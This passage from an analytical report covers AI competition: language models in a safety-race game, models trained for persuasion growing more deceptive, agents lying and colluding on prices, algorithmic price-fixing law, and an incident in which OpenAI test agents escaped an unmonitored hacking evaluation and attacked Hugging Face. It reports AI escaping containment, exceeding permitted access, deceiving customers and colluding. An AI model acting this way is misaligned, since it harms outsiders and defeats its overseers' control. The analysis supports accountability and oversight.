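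The small stakes make the 56% a poor estimate of how companies behave. At a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect to earn 14p each, while two who always chose Safe could expect £1.18. Many people will gamble with a pound for the fun of winning. An executive might be more careful with a company's survival at stake, or less careful with billions of dollars to win, and the experiment can't show which. The participants also had no testers warning them, no board to persuade and no regulator. Their Unsafe choices could harm only themselves, whereas much of the concern about AI involves harm to outsiders.

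The tendency to copy a rival's last move is more likely to apply outside the game. People often do the same in experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so it doesn't depend on the details of this race. But the researchers didn't control the rivals' moves, so they can't be sure that a rival's Unsafe move causes an Unsafe reply. They could test this by having a computer choose the rival's moves at random.

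### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), a team that includes both designers of the game, had seven language models play it, each against a copy of itself. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time over the first five rounds. The rate was lower for GPT-5-nano (17%), Claude Sonnet 5 (22%), Claude Opus 5 (33%) and GPT-5.4-nano (54%), and higher for the three Gemini models (73% to 83%).

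The models also responded differently to the maximum risk. The table shows the percentage of Unsafe choices. Each figure for the models is based on 20 simulated players, and the human figures exclude the first round.

| Maximum risk | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano | People | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 | 57.7 | 64.0 | 83.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
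| 60% | 15.1 | 49.6 | 55.8 | 70.8 | 72.3 | 80.1 |
| 90% | 14.5 | 56.7 | 56.4 | 62.6 | 53.9 | 69.9 |

GPT-5-nano was cautious even at 10% risk, where caution lowers the score. The Gemini models became more careful as the risk rose, but they still chose Unsafe more than half the time at 90%. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Those are the better choices at both levels if two identical players must either both always choose Safe or both always choose Unsafe. But Opus 5 played only against a copy of itself, so its restraint at high risk might not last against a more aggressive rival.

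GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human one, but it played differently. When Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven common patterns of play, they found human games in all eleven, while over half of GPT-5.4-nano's games fitted none of them. 95% of GPT-5-nano's games followed one of three mostly Safe patterns.

The team also ran races with three, four and five companies, using only the two GPT models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16.2%, 26.8% and 21.9% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 83.7%, 87.0% and 84.0%. Neither became steadily less safe as the number of rivals grew, although in most economic models of a race, more competitors bring more danger. This isn't a fair test of that prediction, because the points also change with the number of companies. If everyone chooses Safe, each company earns 1 point a round in a race of two but loses 0.2 in a race of five.

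### Handing the decision to a model

Suppose Tilbury asks a language model every Monday whether to release the next version of Clerk, its invoice-paying software, or test it for another week. If models behaved as they did in the game, the answer would depend heavily on which one Tilbury had bought. At a maximum risk of 60% in the game, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 15% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 80%. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) reports something similar for price wars. When models ran five competing firms, how easily the market crashed depended on the model as well as on the market's rules.

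The instructions might matter even more. Pham and colleagues told models that the executive they represented had one of six attitudes to risk. The boldest description raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points over the most cautious one, depending on the model. In people, measured differences in attitude to risk had made almost no difference to their choices. An employee at Tilbury who writes "our chief executive is comfortable with risk" as background could therefore decide the release policy without meaning to. Tilbury would still be responsible for the policy, but it would have made the important choices when it picked the model and wrote the instructions.

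If Marsden bought the same model, the two companies might also make the same choice at the same time. This could prevent a race if the model was cautious, or start one if it wasn't. Two groups of human managers would be less likely to make matching choices.

Tilbury would also need to check that the model understood the problem, because a confident recommendation to release Clerk is not evidence that the model has weighed the risk. Pham and colleagues quizzed one small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B, about the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and expected earnings 17% of the time. With identical rules, it never chose Unsafe when the story around the game was about technology, but did so up to a third of the time with other stories. The leading models of late 2026 would almost certainly do better on the arithmetic,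 but the team did not give this quiz to the seven models in the main comparison.

### Models trained to win an audience

In the race game, players explicitly choose between Safe and Unsafe. A company might also make its AI less honest without choosing to, by training it to win customers. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories.

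For each item, a model wrote two versions. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 audience members with different life stories, who commented on both versions and chose one. El and Zou then trained the writing model on the version most of the audience preferred. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. Each task used 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. El and Zou instructed the writing models to stay truthful.

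Training made the models somewhat more persuasive. With text feedback, Llama's sales pitches beat those of the untrained model 55.9% of the time, and Qwen's social media posts won 57.5% of the time. GPT-4o then checked the messages for harmful content. The table shows the percentage it flagged before and after training with text feedback.

| Harm | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
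|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Encouraging unsafe behavior on social media | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

Nine of the ten rates went up, but the percentages in the paper's summary make some of the increases sound larger than they were. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is Llama's change from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches in 1,024. The 188.6% rise in disinformation is more serious, because Qwen went from about 17 false posts to 49. The summary also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, although these results come from different models, Llama and Qwen respectively.

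The link between winning and deceiving is also less consistent than the paper's title suggests. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly more successful, winning 50.5% of the time. Llama's posts became more popular while containing less disinformation.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and place of residence. Misrepresentation in sales pitches still rose by an average of 18%, and populist rhetoric by 19%. Disinformation in elections didn't change, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly. Disinformation on social media rose by an average of 9%, but only because one of the four trained models produced much more of it. The results for sales pitches and populist rhetoric are therefore the most convincing.

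*Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, an article in the DeepLearning.AI newsletter, criticized the use of a few simulated people to represent large human audiences. The criticism is fair, but El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons. This confirms that the training made the pitches more appealing. It doesn't show that a seller could keep deceiving customers, because these people never received the product. A buyer who was promised a silicone case and got a plastic one might return it and leave a bad review, and a company that trained its model on returns and reviews might make the model more honest.

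The experiment is also more about pleasing an audience than about rivalry. The two competing messages came from the same model, and a monopolist that wanted to sell more could train its model in the same way. Competition would make the problem worse if it pushed companies to do more of this training or to check the results less carefully.

### Later tests of AI agents in business

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that training a model to benefit a company always makes it lie more. The researchers had 18 models act as customer service agents who knew that a customer was entitled to something, such as a refund. The agents' instructions favored the company but never told them to lie. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 almost never lied, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half of the cases. When the researchers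 trained a few models to favor the company's interest, lying did not rise significantly. However, this experiment differed from El and Zou's and was small enough to miss a modest increase.

The study also found that, among the models that lied often, simulated customers who began with little trust in the agent caught 72% of the lies, while those who began with a lot of trust caught 32%. A company with a good reputation might therefore get away with more deception, at least for a while.

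In *MemeEconomy* (2026), models under financial pressure in a simulated market chose harmful content even though it earned less on average. Agents that behaved more ethically tended to make more money. Outside the market, the models judged 81 of 92 memes harmful, but under pressure in the market they acknowledged the harm in only 49 of them. A company that let such a model run part of its business could harm the public and lose money.

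In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that ran rival vending machine businesses for a simulated year, usually with four agents in each simulation. Their instructions were to run the business profitably and didn't mention deception. Of the 2,583 emails the agents sent one another, 12.6% contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to fix prices. False claims were the most common.

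An agent's odds of sending a dishonest email were 1.65 times as high after it had received one, and 1.58 times as high when it was short of stock. This resembles the human race game, in which people copied a rival's Unsafe choices and, less clearly, took more risks when they were behind. As in that game, these are associations, because the researchers didn't randomly assign which agents received a dishonest email or ran short of stock. Li and colleagues found no sign that models which earned more when running a business alone were more or less honest towards their rivals, so a company couldn't use a model's business skill to judge how it would treat competitors.

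## Pricing software and the firms that use it

Some of the AI agents that ran rival vending machine businesses emailed one another proposals to fix prices. Pricing software can keep prices high without any messages. Landlords, gas stations, online shops and other ordinary businesses use it, and many buy it from an outside supplier. Unlike a race to release AI, which may leave all the competitors worse off, pricing software may benefit all of them while their customers pay more.

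### Pooled data and separate programs

Competitors can raise prices by giving confidential data to the same supplier of pricing software. Suppose four landlords in a district each own 100 apartments, and one has eight empty. She would normally cut the rent, because she can't tell whether the other three are also short of tenants. But if all four send their signed leases and vacancies to one supplier, its program can show that the others are filling their apartments at $2,000 a month and recommend that she hold out for the same rent. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with the supplier as the hub and the landlords as the spokes.

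Prices can also rise when each firm runs its own program and shares nothing with its competitors. The programs react to one another's public prices, and each learns that price cuts are unprofitable. Economists call this autonomous algorithmic collusion, meaning that algorithms produce prices above the competitive level although nobody designed them to. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the word "collusion" here doesn't imply that the programs intend anything.

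### How punishing a price cut keeps prices high

Suppose two gas stations face each other across a road, and each station's program sets a high or a low price every day. The table shows invented figures for a station's daily profit.

| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
| Station charges high | $1,000 | $300 |
| Station charges low | $1,400 | $600 |

If the stations competed for only one day, they would face a prisoner's dilemma, and both would charge the low price and earn $600. But they compete every day. Suppose both programs charge the high price until one of them cuts, then both charge the low price for three days before returning to the high price. A station that cuts earns $1,400 on the first day and $600 on each of the next three, or $3,200 over the four days. It would have earned $4,000 if it had kept its price high.

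This works only if the punishment comes quickly. If the rival took a week to notice the cut, the station would gain $2,800 in that week and lose only $1,200 in the three days of low prices that followed. A program that checks the rival's price every few minutes removes most of the gain from cutting.

Nobody has to write this rule into the software. A method called Q-learning gives each price a score in each situation and updates the score after every round:

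new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit this round + δ × best score in the next situation)

Here α is the weight the program gives to its latest experience, and δ is the value of a dollar earned one round later. Suppose α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95. An income of $1,000 a day forever is then worth $20,000, and we can start both prices with that score. If the station keeps its price high, the score for the high price stays at $20,000. If it cuts, it earns $1,400 that day but starts a three-day price war, where the best score is only about $18,860. The score for cutting falls to about $19,900, even though the cut raised that day's profit. The program will then usually choose the high price.

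### Programs that learn by trial and error

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let Q-learning programs compete in a simulated market. In the basic version, two programs sold similar products, chose from 15 prices and had a memory of one round. They couldn't communicate and started with no information about the market. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings and measured profits on a scale from 0% (ordinary competition) to 100% (a monopoly). Profits were between 70% and 90%. In another version, they were 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

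High prices alone don't prove collusion, since a poor program might fail to find the most profitable price. The researchers therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program responded by cutting its own price, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut lost money in more than 95% of cases. When the programs had no memory, and so couldn't punish a cut, their profits stayed close to the competitive level.

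At a typical setting, the programs needed an average of 850,000 rounds to settle down, which would take about eight years if they changed prices every five minutes, though they began to raise prices much earlier. A firm could train its program in a simulation before using it, but the programs' coordination depended heavily on which rival they had trained with. When trained programs faced new rivals, profits fell from 85% to about 20% on the same scale. The programs then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time.

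### Gas stations in Germany

The best evidence from a real market comes from a study of German gas stations by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. Pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017, but no public record shows which ones bought it. The researchers tracked four pricing habits, including how often a station changed its price each day and how fast it reacted to rivals, and counted a station as an adopter if at least two of them changed suddenly within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, according to a summary by two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*.

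Stations that buy software may differ from those that don't, so comparing the two groups directly could mislead. The team therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted the software. A brand's head office may help its stations pay for new technology, which gives a station a reason to adopt that has little to do with its local rivals.

Adoption raised margins by about 15%, or 1.5 cents per liter for a station that had been making 10 cents. There was no such increase at stations without local competitors, which suggests that the software raised margins by weakening competition and not just by predicting demand better. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40%. Adopters in these areas also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a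 price increase, a pattern that resembles the punishment in the simulations.

The study can't show whether the stations pooled data or ran separate programs, because the team didn't know who supplied each station's software. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities find out which stations use which software. They also say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behavior by any supplier or brand.

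### Language models that set prices

Language models don't need hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) ran pairs of GPT-4 agents for only 300 rounds in much the same simulated market that Calvano and colleagues used. They told each agent to maximize long-run profit and said nothing about cooperating with a rival or avoiding price cuts.

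The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. One set repeated that profit was the main goal, while the other mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the profit-focused set led to higher prices and near-monopoly profits. A manager could easily choose one wording over the other without realizing that it affects what customers pay. The team later found similar results with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

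Each agent wrote plans for its next round, which let the researchers test one possible cause. They replaced some of these plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and the agents then set higher prices. Concern about price wars can therefore keep prices up. But only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the original plans mentioned a price war, so the test doesn't show how much of the overall increase this concern explains.

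Anthropic found that its own models also avoid competing on price (*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, 2026). In the study, three to eight agents sold goods that cost them all the same. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched prices to the penny by reading a public list.

### How far the results apply to real markets

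Most of these simulations use identical programs, but real competitors buy different software and want different things from it. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the agents, most of which ran on the language model DeepSeek-R1. A "patient" agent pursued long-term profit, while a "short-sighted" one pursued mainly immediate profit.

| Competing programs | Price above the competitive level |
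|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| One larger model, one smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences between the firms lowered prices, as did having four or five sellers instead of two or three. A difference in model size did not, because the smaller model followed the larger one's prices. Fish and colleagues, however, found that prices stayed high even when firms used different kinds of pricing agent, so the effect of mixing software probably depends on which programs the competing firms use.

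Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a harsher market in which all firms sell the same product and the cheapest gets every customer. Most ordinary learning programs eventually charged close to cost, although some took millions of rounds. Language models that were given their rival's past prices and set a new price every round kept prices high. But models that were given only a summary and updated their pricing plan every 25 rounds moved toward competitive prices when they faced each other. How a firm sets up the software can therefore matter as much as which model it buys.

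The simulations and the German study are good evidence that separate programs can raise prices where two or three sellers can see each other's prices and react quickly. The evidence is much weaker for a market with dozens of sellers. Simulated markets also leave out some reasons that real sellers cut prices. For example, a gas station might lower its price because its own costs have fallen, and a rival's program would have to distinguish this from an attempt to win customers from the rival.

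### Why a firm buys what its rivals have

A firm has more reason to buy pricing software once its competitors use it. In the German areas with two or three stations, margins didn't rise until the last station adopted the software. The first station to adopt it must have had other reasons, such as saving staff time, reacting faster to oil prices or getting help with the cost from its brand. The last station could raise its own margin by adopting it, and its rivals' margins rose too.

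A firm that doesn't adopt AI pricing software may also lose business to rivals with better software. Bichler and colleagues found that language models earned more than simpler learning programs, partly by undercutting the simpler programs while those were still experimenting. Firms seem to be adopting these tools. Fish and colleagues cite research showing that the share of pricing jobs that involve AI has grown more than tenfold since 2010, and they report that Delta Air Lines and Alibaba's secondhand marketplace have adopted generative AI pricing tools.

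Competition can push firms to adopt software that weakens competition between them. A landlord also has a reason to pool data, because the supplier's advice becomes more useful with each landlord who joins. But a landlord who stays out can undercut the others and fill every apartment, so the arrangement lasts only if enough landlords choose not to undercut.

### The case against RealPage

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to large landlords. The US Justice Department sued it in 2024 and later added several landlords as defendants. The department alleged that the software used confidential data from competing landlords and had features that limited rent reductions, and that RealPage hosted meetings where competitors shared sensitive information. The case was among the first to accuse companies of coordinating with competitors through software, according to Reuters'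 *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price* (2025).

In November 2025, RealPage agreed to settle. Under the proposed terms, its software can't use competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent, and RealPage can train its models on that data only if it is at least 12 months old. The company must also redesign the features that limited rent cuts and accept a court-appointed monitor for three years. Rico (2025) reported that RealPage paid the government no damages and admitted no wrongdoing.

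The landlord Greystar, which manages over 820,000 apartments according to Courthouse News, also settled. *Final Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina, bars Greystar from using software that draws on other landlords' confidential data and from agreeing with another landlord, even tacitly, to use a particular program. LivCor, another landlord, agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026).

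In a separate suit brought by renters, a federal court approved a settlement of nearly $360 million in the fall of 2026 (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). It covers people who rented apartments in properties licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025. If Greystar's apartments were the only ones involved, the settlement would come to about $440 per apartment, or $5 a month over those seven years. The real figure is probably lower, because many other landlords used the software. Whether that is enough to discourage landlords depends on how much the software raised rents. The court never ruled on that or on whether anyone broke the law, and the defendants who settled deny wrongdoing.

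The federal settlement prohibits the most direct way of pooling current data. *Rent Price Fixing?* (2025), by lawyers for landlords at Morris, Manning & Martin, is therefore too dismissive in telling landlords they could continue "mostly with business as usual". But the settlement does not restrict the use of public data, and the judgment against Greystar counts asking rents on a listing website as public. A program that reads those rents has the same kind of information that Anthropic's agents used to match prices to the penny.

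### Why the law needs an agreement

The government based its case on Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. A court needs evidence that two or more parties made an agreement, because a high price isn't illegal in itself. The same section limits what AI developers can agree with one another.

Landlords who pool data through pricing software leave evidence when they sign contracts with the supplier, send it their leases and sometimes attend its meetings. They can still argue that each of them dealt only with the supplier, not with other landlords. A court dismissed a lawsuit against Las Vegas hotels that used the same pricing software, partly because the plaintiffs didn't show that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2025.

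Separate programs leave no such evidence. If two gas stations that never communicate each buy pricing software and tell it to maximize profit, a court has no agreement to find, even if their margins rise by 40%. Clark and Ershov conclude that adopting pricing software independently wouldn't break competition law in most countries. Courts have tolerated tacit collusion between people partly because it seemed difficult to achieve, and Calvano and colleagues argue that software may make it easier. A court would also have difficulty deciding what to order the stations to do, since it couldn't sensibly tell them to ignore each other's prices.

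California and New York passed laws on pricing algorithms in October 2025. California's Assembly Bill 325 covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning one that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. The law prohibits using one as part of a conspiracy and pressuring another business to adopt the prices it recommends. It also makes it easier to bring a case, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. But they still have to show a conspiracy or pressure, and the two gas stations engaged in neither.

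New York's law applies only to rental housing but goes further. It prohibits landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the advice of software that collects and analyzes data from two or more landlords. A tenant's lawyer therefore doesn't have to prove that the landlords agreed with one another. The law mainly targets shared software like RealPage's.

When firms use separate pricing programs, Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities test a firm's software in a simulated version of its market. An investigator could force a price cut, as the researchers did, and check whether the software punishes it. Investigators can't make people repeat their decisions under such controlled conditions. But testing the language model alone could miss the problem, because Bichler and colleagues found that prices also depend on what data the model receives and how often it acts. Banning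 instructions to collude wouldn't be enough either, since the agents that Fish and colleagues tested had no such instructions.

### Who chooses the price

When competitors pool data through pricing software, the supplier and the firms are the strategic actors. The supplier designs a program that uses rivals' data, and each landlord shares its own data expecting others to do the same. The software does the calculations, so it makes sense to treat it as a tool and hold the people and companies that make and use it responsible.

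When firms each run their own pricing program, the software makes many of the strategic choices. A language model that keeps its price up because a cut might start a price war is choosing based on a rival's likely response. A Q-learning program has only a table of scores, but those scores reflect how rivals have reacted, and the firm's customers still pay the higher price.

The firm still decides whether to use the software, what goal and data to give it, and whether to keep it once profits rise. In the experiments, changing the goal or the data often brought prices down. A gas station owner may not have known this when buying the software, but can ask the supplier to test how the goal and data affect prices. Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official whom Fish and colleagues quote, told companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." That is a reasonable standard for a company's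 own checks, but US antitrust law still gives him little basis for charging a firm whose program learned to keep prices high without an agreement.

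## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI's AI agents left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do this, but OpenAI had set the conditions of the test, and its staff had several chances to stop it.

### How OpenAI ran the test

The test measured how well AI models can attack software. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards against dangerous hacking that its products have. In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) said these were "intentionally not enabled" because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. This aim is reasonable, since testers learn little from a model that refuses to hack, and OpenAI uses the results to decide which safeguards a product will need.

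OpenAI's failure to watch the agents more closely is harder to defend. The company had a system that checks models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this system covered many training runs and most staff use of coding agents, but not these tests. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026), Booth cites an OpenAI employee who said that models under evaluation run on a separate system that the company doesn't monitor by default. OpenAI had therefore removed two layers of protection from the same agents at once. Zack Korman, who runs a company that oversees AI agents, told Booth that failing to watch a hacking test carefully was "irresponsible". Korman has a commercial interest in monitoring, but OpenAI now requires it for such tests.

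OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It improved those monitors using what it learned from the attack, so the older version might not have done as well.

Some other monitoring was running, and it worked. The dates in the table come mostly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
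|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | Let the work continue |
| June 27 | A security alert, which they traced to the hacking test | Advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| July 5 | Signs that agents had taken control of an internal service | Took the service offline, made fixes and resumed testing on July 7 |
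| July 19 and 20 | Another alert, which led them to the Hugging Face attack | Blocked the test and told Hugging Face |

The decision to resume on July 7 matters most, because the agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July 5 alert didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. But one team had seen an agent using it in May, and the staff who investigated the June alert had also found it.

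The incident is a good example of why Christian List wants to hold companies themselves responsible, as well as individuals. Perhaps no one at OpenAI both knew enough to see the danger and had the authority to stop the test. The company was still responsible for setting up its procedures that way. It has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

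### Why an internal test counts as deployment

Two models took part in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that did most of the damage. OpenAI never meant to release the research model, but using a model inside the company is also deployment. OpenAI gave this model tasks, tools and a lot of computing power, and chose which protections to leave out. Hugging Face would have suffered the same harm if the model had been on sale.

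Testing a product can put outsiders at risk, even though it isn't the same as using it. If a carmaker tests a prototype on a public road, other people there have the same interest in its brakes as they would if the car were on sale. OpenAI believed its test environment was sealed off, but Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI contractor, told Booth that it never truly was.

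OpenAI applied the safeguards to its products but not to its tests. The research model therefore had weaker protections than the company's products, even though it was more capable than any of them. After the attack, OpenAI found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems during this test if they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Booth reports that no law governs the security of AI systems that companies use internally.

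### What OpenAI disclosed

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had attacked it, but it did not know who. The next day, OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked the company whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI discovered on July 20 that its own agents were responsible and said so publicly on July 21.

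OpenAI disclosed the attack soon after learning of it, though it had no legal duty to do so. According to Booth, California and New York require large AI companies to report a safety incident only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said the version that legislators first passed would have required OpenAI to report the attack, but the final version was weaker after lobbying by OpenAI and others.

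Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defense, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI published a long technical report on August 26. Forlini notes that it left out the instructions OpenAI's researchers had given the agents, which would help outsiders judge how far those instructions encouraged the agents to keep trying regardless of the consequences.

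On the same day, the evaluation group METR and the AI safety organization Redwood Research published their own review. OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, so they studied what the agents did after testing resumed but not the decisions in May and June to let the work continue. METR said it had not assessed how well OpenAI's safeguards or investigation had worked. As a result, the public has independent evidence about the agents' behavior but relies mostly on OpenAI's own account of what its managers knew.

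### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI blocked the hacking test on July 20 and stopped all training and use of the research model on July 25, though it found another active copy four days later. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the latest models it planned to release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI said the work had come "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". It called such delays pacing, the idea behind the name of the "Pacing the Frontier" petition.

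### Whether competition played a part

No evidence published so far ties OpenAI's choices before the attack to competition. OpenAI left the safeguards off to learn how dangerous its models were, which a company without rivals would also want to know. Resuming the test two days after a serious alert looks hasty, and a company with rivals has a reason to hurry. But the staff may have believed they had fixed the problem.

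Competition could have indirectly reduced monitoring, which uses computing power and engineers' time that a company could otherwise spend on making its models more capable. Both are worth more to a company that is trying to stay ahead. But a monopolist might also have saved money on monitoring, because much of the harm from an escape falls on outsiders such as Hugging Face.

This assessment would change if someone found a message from early July in which a person wanted to restart the test because of Google or Anthropic. The government investigators who have demanded OpenAI's documents are the most likely to find one.

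OpenAI's pause delayed important training while its rivals were still competing, so competition didn't make stopping impossible. But a delay is much easier to justify to investors after an embarrassing attack than before one. A manager who wanted to stop the test on June 27 would have had only an alert to justify it.

### "Rogue" agents and the managers behind them

Many researchers describe the incident as coordination among misaligned agents, meaning agents that pursued aims their developers did not intend. The evidence includes METR and Redwood's finding that about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent often assigned work to the others. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, the testing organization, called the incident a wake-up call about losing control of powerful AI. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained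 that few people seemed ready to acknowledge its implications.

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to this way of describing it. They argue that a model has no intent or knowledge, and that its outputs are "simply the result of processes and decisions made by humans". On their account, OpenAI had ordinary failures of safety management over 64 days, from the first warning in May until it shut down the last copy of the model. They fear that investigators who begin by asking why the agents misbehaved will end up defending the company, because if the agents were unpredictable and nobody could control them, it is easy to conclude that nobody was at fault.

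Their worry is reasonable. OpenAI called the attack "unprecedented", which was true of the attack as a whole, but its staff had already seen agents get onto the internet without permission and take control of an internal service. They could have foreseen that agents might escape again, even if they couldn't have predicted that Hugging Face would be the target.

Nguyen and colleagues go too far when they attribute everything the agents did to human decisions. Extracts OpenAI published from the agents' reasoning show them responding differently to the same situation. One noted that attacking Hugging Face was "potentially outside intended scope" but considered continuing because the attack might help it complete its task. Another called the activity "clearly unethical" and declined to take part. OpenAI's managers had made the same decisions about safeguards for both agents, so those decisions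 can't explain the difference. Researchers have to study the agents themselves to understand why some joined and others refused.

However, that doesn't make OpenAI any less responsible. Suppose Tilbury, the imaginary maker of the invoice-paying software Clerk, tests Clerk with its spending limits switched off. During the test, Clerk finds a way to pay a bill from a neighboring company's bank account. Tilbury notices, changes a password and restarts the test, and Clerk then takes money from a different neighbor. Nobody at Tilbury chose either account, so Clerk did select its own means. But Tilbury switched off the limits and restarted the test when it already knew what Clerk might do, so the second neighbor has a strong complaint against Tilbury.

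Calling a model "misaligned" can even strengthen the case against its developer. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating and for tampering with the systems around them, which probably made such behavior more common. Explaining the attack by the model's aims therefore leads back to OpenAI's own choices in training.

"Rogue" is a worse word because it suggests that the agents betrayed a blameless company. It excuses the company less when the speaker adds what the company knew. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, for example, uses the word to summarize a lawsuit that accuses OpenAI of knowing its agents were out of control and failing to rein them in.

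The two accounts differ more over what to fix. Researchers who see misalignment as the problem will want better training, while Nguyen and colleagues want investigators to concentrate on what managers decided and which safeguards they chose. They say there is no evidence that these agents were uncontrollable. OpenAI's finding that its ordinary protections greatly reduced the behavior supports this view, but it doesn't prove that those protections would always work, especially against more capable models. An OpenAI employee told Booth that models had escaped their test environments before, and that it was impossible to fix every weakness a creative AI might find. OpenAI needs better training and better management, and its published plans include both.

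Nguyen and colleagues also point out that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. They call this "telling", though the firings alone don't show the company's reasons. If the researchers warned managers about the tests, their testimony would matter more for deciding who was responsible than any further analysis of the agents' messages.

### The California lawsuit

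On September 29, 2026, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. Hugging Face is not a party to the suit. *OpenAI is sued over the rogue agents that hacked Hugging Face* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that this appeared to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its rogue systems.

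LASST claims that OpenAI broke California's anti-hacking law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's computers without permission, or causing its agents to do so. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST also accuses OpenAI of taking or using data and introducing a "computer contaminant". LASST argues that OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying its agents caused the harm autonomously, because a California law bars that defense.

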